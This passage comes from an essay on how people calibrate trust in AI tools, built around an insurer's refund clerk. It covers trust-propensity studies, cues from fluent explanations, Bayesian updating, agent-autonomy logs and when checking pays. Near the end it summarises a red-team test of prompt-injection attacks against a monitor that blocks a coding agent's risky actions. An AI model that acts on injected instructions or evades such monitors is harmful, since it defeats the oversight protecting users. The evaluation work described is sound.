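The best figures come from research on trust between people. A 2007 meta-analysis by Colquitt, Scott and LePine combined results from 119 articles on trust among adults at work. Ten samples, with 1,514 people in all, included measures of both propensity to trust and trust itself. After correction for measurement error, the correlation between the two was 0.27. The correlations between trust and perceived ability, benevolence and integrity were between 0.62 and 0.67.

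Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two measures share. Propensity therefore accounts for about 7% of the differences in trust, and perceived ability for about 45%. When Colquitt and colleagues put all four measures into one model, propensity still had a small weight of its own, 0.12, compared with 0.39 for ability. Most of these workers probably knew the boss or colleague they were rating, so the correlation of 0.27 may understate how much propensity matters when people first meet.

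Other meta-analyses help less with this question. Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2025) published a correction that added a missing list of studies to a larger review of trust between people. That review covers 338 studies, but it treats propensity as one of the outcomes to explain. Razin and Feigh combined results from questionnaires on trust in automation and robots to see how the components of trust affect one another. Their model covers only trust that people are conscious of and can report, so it can't show what those people go on to do. There was also less research on trust in machines to combine, and *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) had correlations from only 16 studies.

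*More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) reports a small experiment on the difference between first and later trust in a machine. The researchers introduced 28 people to a humanoid household robot. The participants watched a short demonstration, completed questionnaires and rated their trust in the robot. It then drove towards them twice, and they rated their trust again after each approach. The table gives the correlations between their trust and three things measured beforehand.

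| Measured before the robot approached | First trust | Trust after one approach | Trust after two approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust automation | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Negative attitude to robots | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.57 |
| Anxiety at the time | −0.59 | −0.36 | −0.31 |

The top row fits the theory that propensity matters less as people gain experience, and its last figure was no longer statistically significant. But the fall could easily be chance, because with so few participants a correlation of 0.42 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.69, and 0.20 with anything from about −0.19 to 0.53. People's attitude to robots specifically stayed at least as strongly related to their trust throughout, which is another reason to ask about the kind of system in question.

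Miller and colleagues also found that anxiety could account for the link between propensity and initial trust. Participants who were less inclined to trust automation were more nervous about the robot, and those who were more nervous trusted it less. If the same is true in the refunds office, some of the clerks' early distrust may be nerves about a new program. A quiet morning practising on old files might then reduce it more than a lecture on the program's accuracy.

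*Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation* (Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 drone operators, illustrates the difference between a general propensity to trust automation and a judgement of a particular system. Operators with at least 100 hours in crewed aircraft had about the same propensity to trust automation as those with less, but they rated the uncrewed systems as less trustworthy. Flying crewed aircraft had apparently made them more critical of these systems without making them warier of automation in general.

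Grindley and colleagues also report that the competence, benevolence and integrity parts of the propensity scale predicted how trustworthy the operators found the systems. The scale's developers warn against interpreting its parts separately, so the safer conclusion is only that propensity as a whole was related to the ratings. The survey didn't measure how the operators used the aircraft.

*Trust in AI Revisited* surveyed 97 employees of a large Swiss bank about AI, repeating an earlier survey of students about ChatGPT. Employees who were more inclined to trust found AI more trustworthy. Employees' views of AI's performance did not significantly predict their trust in it, although students' views had. The study suggests that disposition may matter more than people's assessment of the system. That is possible, but every measure came from the same questionnaire, and someone who tends to answer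 favourably will do so throughout. With 97 people, the survey could also have missed a modest effect of performance.

### From trust to reliance

There is less evidence on what people do. Colquitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between trust and risk-taking, which included delegating an important task and choosing not to monitor someone. They report no separate link between propensity and risk-taking once the model included trust and the other perceptions. If propensity affects behaviour only through trust, multiplying its correlation with trust (0.27) by 0.42 gives a rough correlation of 0.11 between propensity and risk-taking, which would account for about 1% of the variation.

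The results for machines are mixed. Jessup and colleagues could predict people's bets from the reworded scale. In Miller's experiment, participants told the robot to stop when it came uncomfortably close, and the distance they chose was not significantly related to their propensity to trust or to their trust in the robot. Distance may be a bad measure of reliance, because a person can trust a robot and still not want it close.

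In the British study, people imagined sending up to £10 to a stranger or an unfamiliar robot. The recipient would get three times the amount and could send some back. Propensity to trust people predicted how much they sent the robot about as well as propensity to trust machines did. But propensity to trust machines better predicted what people thought of two robots they saw on video and whether they would want to use them.

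### Why people use what they say they don't trust

Large surveys show an even wider gap between trust and behaviour. In the survey by Gillespie, Lockey and KPMG, fewer than half of respondents were willing to trust AI, yet two-thirds relied on its output at work without checking its accuracy. The first figure covers everybody and the second covers only AI use at work, so the difference between them isn't the share of people who are unwilling to trust AI but rely on it unchecked. Some people must do this, though, and they aren't necessarily inconsistent.

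People may think of different things depending on what they are asked about. Someone asked whether she trusts AI might think of faked videos, lost jobs and companies that collect too much data. When asked about her work, she thinks of the assistant that has summarised her emails for a year without trouble.

Another explanation is that people compare their trust with the risk they see, as Mayer and colleagues describe, so a little trust is enough when they think little can go wrong. That is reasonable for a draft email to a colleague, but less so for a refund, where a clerk may see little risk because the customer is the one who loses money.

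Checking also takes her time immediately, while a wrong figure may go unnoticed for months, or forever. A clerk who suspects that three of today's sixty figures are wrong doesn't know which three, and finding out would take ten hours. If the office expects her to finish the queue by five o'clock, her opinion of the program hardly affects what she does. Convenience and embarrassment had a similar effect on the students Pal and colleagues interviewed.

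The two-thirds figure doesn't show how often each person skips the check, so it could include both someone who skips it once a month and someone who never checks anything. It is also self-reported, and the true share may be higher because employees know they are supposed to check. Even with these limits, a manager can't assume that a clerk with a low opinion of AI is checking its work.

### What to do with a score

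A propensity score is most useful for a group about to start using a new system. If the clerks average 4.3 out of 5, the manager has reason to show them some of the program's wrong figures on the first day, before they get used to paying without checking. If they average 2.1, he might start by letting them compare its figures with refunds they have already worked out. The scores should matter less after a few weeks, when the clerks have their own results to go on.

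He would learn more by adding a few questions about the program itself. He could ask each clerk how many of the next hundred refunds she expects the program to get wrong, and later compare her answer with the actual number. He could also ask what would make her stop relying on it, since the usual propensity item doesn't cover that.

Questions about checking may be better still. *Automation Induced Complacency Potential* tested ten new items on 475 people online. The items fell into two groups, one about using automation to lighten a workload and the other about attitudes to monitoring it. Only attitudes to monitoring were related to how complacent people said they would be in hypothetical situations, with a correlation of −0.42, and they improved on every other measure of individual differences in the study. The result still needs a test with real work, but asking about checking seems a sensible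 way for a manager to find out who will do it.

He would gain little by choosing staff by their propensity scores and giving the refund program only to clerks who distrust machines, because the correlation between scores and risk-taking is only 0.11. If he hired only from the less trusting half of the applicants, and scores and behaviour follow the usual bell curve, about 46 in every 100 hires would still take more risks than the typical applicant, compared with 50 if he ignored the scores. This estimate is based on trust between people and assumes perfect measurement, so a real questionnaire would probably do worse.

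It isn't clear that he should want distrustful applicants anyway. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found that people who score high on complacency can be better at catching a machine's failures. Wary clerks may also reject many correct refunds, and customers would wait longer for their money. He needs people who can tell a wrong figure from a right one, and he could test for that directly by giving applicants twenty old files, some with errors. The questionnaire is also much easier to fake, because applicants can guess which answers he wants.

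## Judging the system from first impressions and from results

Once the clerk has the refund program on her screen, she can judge it by more than her general opinion of machines. She can see how it presents its figures, hear what her manager thinks of it and read the supplier's claims. These first impressions take no effort to form, but they can easily mislead her. She can also learn how often the program is right by working out some refunds herself, which takes ten minutes for each one.

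### From cues to perceived trustworthiness

Mayer and colleagues describe what a person does with her perceptions of a trustee, but say little about how those perceptions come to be accurate. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a trustworthiness assessment model. The model starts from the fact that nobody can see a system's trustworthiness directly. The clerk can't run the program on every possible file, so she has to infer its accuracy from cues. A cue is any evidence about the system, such as an accuracy rate in the manual, an explanation beside the figure, the supplier's logo or a colleague's opinion.

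The model draws on research into how people judge one another's personalities. It says that the accuracy of a judgement depends on the relevance, availability, detection and utilisation of cues. Suppose the program often gets refunds on cancelled policies wrong. Its error rate on those policies is a relevant cue, but the cue isn't available if the supplier keeps the test report to itself. If the supplier publishes the report behind a faint link on a help page, the clerk might never detect it. Or she might read the report but use it badly, noting the good overall score and forgetting that half of today's files are cancellations. A failure at any of these points can leave her with the wrong idea of the program.

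The cues people notice most easily aren't always relevant. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a human-like manner, which tends to raise trust although a designer could give it to even an inaccurate system. They also cite research in which lay people gave more weight to a few experiences of their own than to large-scale testing. So a clerk who has watched the program get five refunds right may find those five cases more persuasive than a test on ten thousand files.

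Many of her cues come from other people. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues, and cues from the system itself primary cues. A designer tests the program and publishes an accuracy figure, a certification body reads it and issues a label, the manager sees the label and buys the program, and the clerk sees that her manager approves. This saves her much work, but each person in the chain judged the program by his own standards and passed on only part of what he knew. The manager, for example, may approve of it because it cuts costs. Some secondary cues are also fraudulent, as Volkswagen's emissions data were. The expectations behind Kramer's presumptive trust, such as the manager's endorsement and the office's rules, are largely secondary cues, so they are only as reliable as the earlier checks.

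Schlicker and colleagues define even a system's actual trustworthiness relative to the user's standards. A novice who does worse than the system might reasonably settle for 85% accuracy, while an expert might want 95%. This makes sense when the user is the one who suffers from its errors. But they accept that a system becomes more trustworthy when its user lowers her standards. This has an odd result in the refunds office, where a clerk who stopped caring whether customers got the right amount would make the program more trustworthy without anyone improving it. The standard there should probably come from what the insurer owes the customer.

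The model's creators proposed it with support from earlier research but did not test it in an experiment. It is most useful for working out why someone has misjudged a system, because a missing test report and a misread one need different remedies.

### Fluent answers as misleading cues

Users can judge a language model's answer by its wording, its length and often an accompanying explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people read these cues. A model assigns a probability to the answer it chooses, which researchers can use as a measure of its confidence but users normally don't see. Steyvers and colleagues recorded these probabilities for a set of multiple-choice and trivia questions, then had the models explain their answers. They showed people each question with its explanation and asked how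 likely the answer was to be right.

The models' own probabilities were closer to their real accuracy than people's estimates were. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, it arose mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

They also found a discrimination gap, meaning that people were worse than the models' probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the people scored about 0.59 to 0.60. A typical participant would therefore rate a right answer above a wrong one about six times in ten.

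The discrimination gap is the more convincing result. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A participant who knew exactly how often a chatbot is right about ordinary questions would have looked overconfident on this set. This doesn't affect the discrimination scores, which depend only on how people ranked the answers. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, are now old, and the gaps may be different for current systems.

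In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

The wording could be made more useful. People were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure", so the researchers simulated a system whose wording matched its probabilities by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. This narrowed both gaps, but the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most of them didn't know the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of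 those questions. The clerk is in a better position because she can do the sum herself. With accurate warnings, she would know which of the day's sixty files to spend her ten minutes on.

In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) found that adding an explanation to a model's answer increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. An explanation may therefore help a user who can find something in it to check or object to, but its presence alone is very little evidence that the answer is right.

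She also has to notice the flaw. In an experiment reported in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who spotted an error planted in a chain of reasoning reported much less trust, while those who missed it trusted the model nearly as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Missing steps were especially hard to catch. In 27.5% of the trials with an omission, the participant overlooked it and still reported high agreement or trust, compared with 14.5% of the trials with a contradiction. The clerk might well notice if the refund program's explanation subtracted the same fee twice, but she would be less likely to notice if it left out the cancellation date.

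Experience with people can also mislead a clerk about what a program can do. If a friend is fussy about other people's grammar, most of us would expect him to write good sentences, and we would usually be right, because those skills tend to go together. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes work by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on how people form beliefs about language models in the same way. A clerk who has seen a program handle a complicated life policy may assume that it can handle a simple motor policy, but a program's abilities may not go together the way a person's do.

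### Learning from checked results

Checked results are a better cue than any of these, and there is a standard way to work out how far they should change someone's mind. A beta distribution describes a belief about an unknown proportion, in this case the share of refunds that the program calculates correctly. It has two numbers, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which work as if the clerk had already seen *a* right figures and *b* wrong ones. Each right figure she checks adds one to *a*, and each wrong one adds one to *b*. Her estimate of the program's accuracy is the mean:

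*estimate = (a + right figures seen) ÷ (a + b + figures checked)*

Suppose one clerk presumes that the program works and starts at Beta(19,1), so her initial estimate of its accuracy is 19 ÷ 20, or 0.95. A neutral colleague starts at Beta(1,1), which treats every level of accuracy as equally likely and has a mean of 0.5. They check 50 figures and find 45 right. The presumptive clerk's estimate is now 64 ÷ 70, or 0.914, and the neutral clerk's is 46 ÷ 52, or 0.885. If they had checked only ten figures and found nine right, their estimates would be 0.933 and 0.833. The table adds a distrustful colleague, who starts as if she had seen nineteen errors and one success.

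| Starting position | No checks | 10 checked, 9 right | 50 checked, 45 right | 200 checked, 180 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumptive, Beta(19,1) | 0.950 | 0.933 | 0.914 | 0.905 |
| Neutral, Beta(1,1) | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.885 | 0.896 |
| Distrustful, Beta(1,19) | 0.050 | 0.333 | 0.657 | 0.823 |

The presumptive and neutral clerks begin 0.45 apart. The difference is 0.10 after ten checks, 0.03 after fifty, and less than 0.01 after two hundred. It shrinks only as they see results, and fifty checks would take more than eight hours. How many checks are worth making depends on what an error costs. A presumptive clerk who never checks is still at 0.95 after a year, when she has paid about fifteen thousand refunds. It also matters whether "no presumptive trust" means neutrality or distrust, as the bottom row shows. After fifty checks the neutral clerk's estimate almost matches the evidence,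 but the distrustful clerk still thinks the program is wrong a third of the time.

Presumptions differ in strength as well as in level. A clerk who started at Beta(190,10) would also expect 95% accuracy, but the same fifty checks would lower her estimate only to 0.94. Before the checks, both presumptive clerks would predict five errors in the next hundred refunds, so their manager couldn't tell from a forecast alone whose mind is easier to change.

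A clerk who never checks may end up with a worse estimate than her original presumption, because she could take a lack of complaints to mean that the refunds were right. Suppose the program gets one refund in ten wrong, and customers complain about one wrong refund in ten. Out of 500 unchecked refunds, 50 are wrong but only five customers complain. If the clerk counts the other 495 as right, her estimate of the program's accuracy is 514 ÷ 520 from a presumptive start and 496 ÷ 502 from a neutral one. Both come to 0.988, although the program is right only 90% of the time. A neutral start doesn't protect her if she counts errors she can't see as successes.

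The beta calculation says what a person should conclude if she weighs all results equally, but people's memories don't work like that. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, use a model of memory in which each experience with a system leaves a trace. The strength of the trace depends on how often and how recently the person had that experience:

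*strength = log(sum of t⁻ᵈ over past occasions) + random noise*

Here *t* is the time since each occasion and *d* is the rate of decay. If *d* is 0.5, an event from a hundred days ago adds a tenth as much to the sum as one from yesterday. The person's expectation is a blend of remembered results, in which strong memories and those that resemble the present case count more.

Lebiere and colleagues compared the model with people doing a visual search task. They could get help from an automated assistant that answered at once but was right only 70% of the time, or from a human commander who was always right but took five seconds. The model's choices matched the participants' choices well, and its internal estimate of the assistant's reliability was close to their ratings.

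If memory works roughly this way, the order of results matters. Five errors in fifty checks give the same beta estimate regardless of when they happen. But a clerk who found all five on Friday afternoon would probably trust the program less on Monday morning than one who found them a month earlier, and the first clerk's distrust might fade even if the program didn't improve.

### The first visible error

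The same arithmetic shows how much a single error should matter. If the first figure each clerk checks is wrong, the presumptive clerk's estimate should fall from 0.95 to 0.905, and the neutral clerk's from 0.5 to 0.333. After fifty checks, one more error would lower the neutral clerk's estimate only from 0.885 to 0.868. Schlicker and colleagues mention a "first-error effect", in which people give early errors more weight than later ones. Some of this may be reasonable, since the user has little other evidence when an early error occurs.

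In a 2003 study by Dzindolet and co-authors, people trusted an automated aid at first but came to distrust even a reliable one after seeing its mistakes, unless they learned why it might make them. Dietvorst and co-authors reported in 2015 that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it had forecast better than a person. They called this algorithm aversion, a term still in use. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, attribute such losses of trust to the perfect automation schema. They think that good performance can restore some trust in a machine, but not the blind faith people had in it at first.

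Recent studies of language models have found milder reactions. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) measured demand for an AI tool by how much people would pay for it. The average bid fell steadily, by about a cent and a half per error, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The comparison begins at one error, so it can't rule out a larger drop between none and one. The results also didn't support the researchers' prediction that errors on easy tasks would put people off more than errors on hard ones. This is surprising if people judge language models as they judge each other, because they usually lose more confidence in a colleague who fails at something easy.

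In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), survey participants described how their trust had changed after hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. About half (49%) reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Only six people, or 3%, expressed unrestricted trust. Some of those who reported a significant loss hadn't known about hallucinations before, and probably lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example. Their answers are the closest the study comes to showing how people react to a first error. Most of the others seem to have already allowed for some mistakes, and many said that their trust depended on how much was at stake.

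What people think caused an error also matters. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sorted people's comments on three types of chatbot error. Distrust appeared in 17.5% of the responses to hallucinations but only 9.2% of the responses to ordinary factual errors. In about 12% of the responses to factual errors, people blamed their own input. Under the model of Mayer and colleagues, a clerk who thinks she typed the wrong date has no reason to think less of the program. In 40% of the responses to biased answers, people described the bias as a minor problem, and distrust doesn't appear among the reactions listed for bias.

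These studies recorded bids and opinions, not how carefully people checked the next answer, so they don't show how behaviour changes. They are evidence against the idea that one visible mistake usually destroys trust in a language model. People who already expect errors have less trust to lose when they see one. For the refunds office, unnoticed errors are probably a bigger problem, because they leave a clerk's trust unchanged or even increase it.

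### What experienced users of AI agents do

Laboratory experiments rarely last long enough to show how someone treats a system after hundreds of uses, but the logs of AI agents can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval.

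People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving every step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, so they aren't necessarily giving up oversight.

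This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one, but once she switches on automatic approval she has to interrupt it, so the extra interruptions might only replace refusals she used to make. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input, and that the default setting pushes new users towards approving each step. People who disliked the agent's work may also have given up before their 750th session, which would leave a more satisfied group.

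Anthropic has some evidence that the extra freedom was justified. Among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, the company used Claude to decide which tasks had succeeded, and the staff of an AI company may be unusually good at directing the agent.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a rather different pattern in almost 18,000 sessions that open-source programmers had agreed to publish. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, and the rate stayed stable over time. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because the study tracked the rate by calendar date rather than by each user's growing experience. Users also pushed back against 45.7% of the agents' responses by correcting them, rejecting them or reporting failures.

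Baumann and colleagues also examined the code itself, which gives more direct evidence of whether people were right to accept it. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user finally saved, people kept 65.0% of what it produced, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. They may have kept more because the output was better or because they looked at it less carefully. A security scan gives some support to the second explanation. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines in the code that agents wrote almost alone and 0.15 in the shared code. But scanners detect only certain faults, and programmers may hand over different kinds of work from the kinds they share. The programmers were also early adopters who chose to publish their logs, so they may not be typical.

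People who run several agents at once can't watch each one as closely as they could watch a single agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users in data from OpenAI's Codex managed at least three agents at the same time at some point each week. These users may have good reasons to rely on their agents, but we can't tell from the number they run.

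The most detailed evidence about declining scrutiny comes from code review, where a person reads a proposed change before it becomes part of a project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten changes by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the early and late halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Overall, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

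Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines, with the average falling from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The median time between a change arriving and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which Yu and colleagues attribute mostly to changes waiting in a queue. They think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that people inspect less after repeated good experiences, with a growing workload adding to the effect.

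Yu and colleagues tested other explanations. Reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient, because approval of human programmers' changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' changes weren't getting shorter either. When they compared the effects of calendar date and number of reviews, approval followed the number of reviews. If better agents were the whole explanation, one would expect it to follow the date. The two effects are hard to separate, though, because a reviewer's hundredth review always comes later than her tenth.

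The fall in comments is also ambiguous. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them as deeply as before. But a comment usually records a problem that somebody found, so if the agents made fewer mistakes, careful reviewers would comment less and approve more, which is the pattern in the data. Even a drop in effort could be reasonable, since a neutral clerk who has seen 180 right figures out of 200 has grounds to check the next one less closely than the first.

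Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code over time. Without one, the log can look the same whether the agent is improving or the reviewer is getting tired. Interruptions have a similar weakness because they show that a user objected to something, but not whether she was right or how many mistakes she let through. To find out whether the reviewers' trust was deserved, someone would have to independently examine a random sample of the changes they approved. The insurer would have to do the same with its refunds, because its log records that the clerk paid £412.60 but not how much the customer was owed.

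## Deciding what to risk and what to check

An independent audit would show the insurer how often the refund program is wrong, but the clerk would still have to decide whether to spend ten minutes checking the next file. To decide, she needs some idea of what a wrong refund costs, what a check costs and how many errors her checks catch.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a wrong refund costs £400 on average, once the office has counted the wrong amount, the complaint, the time spent correcting it and any compensation. The clerk's ten minutes cost £6 with overheads, and she catches 90% of the errors in the files she checks. A check is worth making when:

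*error rate × detection rate × loss > cost of the check*

The left-hand side is the loss that a check prevents on average. With these numbers, the two sides are equal when the error rate is 6 ÷ (0.9 × 400), or 1.67%, which is one wrong figure in the day's sixty files.

| Program's error rate | Cost per file without checking | Cost per file with checking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £4.00 | £6.40 | Don't check |
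| 1.67% | £6.67 | £6.67 | No difference |
| 3% | £12.00 | £7.20 | Check |
| 5% | £20.00 | £8.00 | Check |

At a 3% error rate, an unchecked file costs an average of £12 (3% of £400). A checked file costs £7.20, made up of £6 for the clerk's time and an average of £1.20 for the errors she misses. At a 1% error rate, a check still costs £6 but prevents an average of only £3.60 in losses.

Always accepting the program's answer is therefore wrong for some programs, and so is always checking it. If the program is wrong 3% of the time, a clerk who accepts everything loses an average of £4.80 a file compared with checking, or £72,000 over a year of 15,000 refunds. At an error rate of 1%, checking everything wastes £2.40 a file, or £36,000 a year. An office that doesn't know the error rate has some reason to begin by checking, because a needless check wastes at most £6, while an error that gets through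 costs £400.

The loss is the hardest number to fill in, and an insurer could easily choose one that suits it. If a customer never notices that her refund is £50 short, the insurer gains £50 from the mistake. An insurer that counted only its own losses would conclude that underpayments aren't worth catching, so the £400 has to include what customers lose.

The clerk may not bear much of the loss either. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of handing work to AI, treats the worker's interests separately from the institution's. Suppose a wrong refund costs the clerk only a reprimand, which she would pay £50 to avoid, and she values her ten minutes at £6. Checking is worthwhile for her only if the program is wrong more than 13.3% of the time. At an error rate of 3%, it would be sensible for her to skip every check, even though the office and its customers would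 lose money.

The loss also differs between files. With £4,000 at stake, checking is worth the cost if the error rate is above 0.17%, but with £40 at stake the rate must be above 16.7%. The manager's rule about recalculating every refund over £400 is a rough version of this that uses the size of the refund as a proxy for the size of the loss. It works badly where the two differ, as when a small payment goes to a thief's bank account and reveals that the account details are easy to change.

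### How hard to check

The clerk can also do a partial check. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a quick look catches the obvious errors, and catching more takes increasingly expensive work, such as an independent calculation or an expert's opinion. She can apply the same rule to this extra work. Suppose a supervisor's second check would cost £10 and raise the share of errors caught from 90% to 98%. It would pay only if the program got more than 31% of refunds wrong with £400 at stake, or more than 0.31% with £40,000 at stake.

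*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) has a similar rule for chains of AI tools, in which each tool works on the output of the one before. Checking the input to a step removes only errors already in that input. If the clerk confirms the payment dates and the program then subtracts the wrong fee, even a perfect check of the dates won't catch the error. The detection rate in the rule should therefore be the share of all errors that a check catches, with the kinds it doesn't look for counted in the total.

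In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, calculates how long a person should spend checking a draft for errors. Lijo treats checking as a search that is most productive in its first few minutes. In the main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but ten hours to deal with if nobody finds it. Checking is worthwhile if more than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. The best checking time rises slowly with the error rate, from about 4 minutes a draft at 2% to about 12 minutes at 10%.

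Surprisingly, 0.85% of the drafts go out with an error in both cases. A better AI system lets the worker finish sooner, but the finished work contains as many errors as before until the system is good enough to leave unchecked. This result depends on the shape of the search curve and holds only roughly under some of the alternatives Lijo tried.

Lijo's result about misjudging the system is more robust. Suppose the system is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time, and a worker believes it errs a tenth as often as it does. She saves about 12 minutes a draft by checking less, but is 33.5 minutes worse off once the later consequences of the missed errors are counted. A worker who believes it errs ten times as often as it does wastes only 7 minutes. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each brief. After he told it that the drafts contained a tenth of their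 real errors, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. The test used one AI model and no people, so it shows that the predicted effect can occur, but not that clerks behave this way.

Some programs also give each answer a confidence score. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the cheapest policy is then to accept answers that score above one threshold, reject those that score below another, and check the rest thoroughly. Suppose rejecting a correct refund costs £30, because a specialist has to rework the file, and the £6 check catches every error. The clerk should pay without checking if the program is at least 98.5% likely to be right, reject without checking if it is less than 20% likely to be right, and check everything in between. Before she can use the scores this way, somebody has to establish that they match the real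 chances of the program being right.

### What it costs to stop checking

If the program errs less than 1.67% of the time, the clerk should stop checking, but she can only find that out by checking. Suppose the error rate is exactly 1.67%. She catches 90% of errors, so each check has a 1.5% chance of finding one. The chance of finding none in *n* checks is 0.985ⁿ, which falls below 5% at the 199th check. So if she finds no errors in 199 checks, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below the break-even rate. Those checks cost £1,194 and take about 33 hours.

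Lijo's shortcut for finding the number of checks is to divide 3 by the error rate they have to rule out. The clerk would see an error rate of 1.5%, so the number of checks is 3 ÷ 0.015, or 200. Unlike the beta estimates, this calculation does not factor in an initial favourable opinion of the program.

Many good programs would fail the test. One that errs 1% of the time is accurate enough to go unchecked, but it would get through 199 checks without a detected error only about one time in six. One that errs 0.1% of the time would pass about 84% of the time. The office could plan from the start to allow one error, but it would then need 315 checks, which would cost £1,890. The 95% confidence level is only a convention, so the office could also accept a lower one. That might be reasonable, since needless checking would cost £36,000 a year.

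The same test for refunds with £4,000 at stake takes about 2,000 clean checks and costs £12,000. The office may not handle that many large refunds in several years, so it should probably keep checking them. Testing a program enough to stop checking it is fairly cheap for routine work but seldom practical for rare and expensive cases.

### When the record no longer applies

The 199 checks are evidence about future refunds only if errors are independent, the program stays the same and nobody is trying to defeat it. Any of these assumptions can fail while the program's log looks normal.

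Errors are often concentrated in particular types of case. Suppose the program gets 40% of cancelled policies wrong and everything else right, and 5% of files are cancellations. The overall error rate is 2%, which is high enough to justify checking under the rule. But if the clerk did her 199 checks in a month with no cancellations, she would find no errors and stop checking. She should draw her sample at random from the full range of files, and look at unusual types separately. If she then checked only the cancellations, the average cost would be £1.10 a file, compared with £6.80 for checking everything and £8 for checking nothing.

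A model update breaks the second assumption, but the office may not have to spend another £1,194, because it can run the new version on the 199 files whose correct refunds the clerk has already worked out. That is a good reason to keep the files and not to show them to the supplier, who could adjust the program to suit them. New kinds of policy will still need new checks.

Some changes happen without notice, so the clerk should keep checking some files. If she checks three random files a day, at a cost of £18, and the error rate jumps to 10%, she will find the first error after about four days on average. If it rises only to 3%, she will need about twelve days, and the program will have produced around 22 wrong refunds by then.

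If nobody checks refunds under £400, a thief can learn this and arrange one for £399. You could not predict this from a record of honest files. Random checks are harder to plan around than a fixed limit, but limiting what the thief can gain from a successful trick is better protection.

One published test illustrates all three problems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that reviews the actions of the company's programming agent and blocks risky ones. Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic hired, tried 72 attacks using hidden instructions, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running with the check. If all 720 attempts were independent, the success rate would be below 0.42% with 95% confidence. But ten runs of the same attack are bound to be similar. If each attack counts only once, the upper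 limit on the success rate is 4.1%.

The same test found that 5.83% of attacks succeeded against a rival, OpenAI's Codex. However, OpenAI released a new version of its checking system shortly before Anthropic published, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the results. The testers had also tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, so attacks tuned on the current one might succeed more often.

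### Whether a missed error is complacency

Suppose the program gets 1% of refunds wrong, the clerk follows the rule and checks none of them, and a customer receives the wrong amount. The mistake doesn't show that she was complacent, though her manager may say so. Following the rule meant accepting some wrong refunds, because catching them would have cost more than the errors did.

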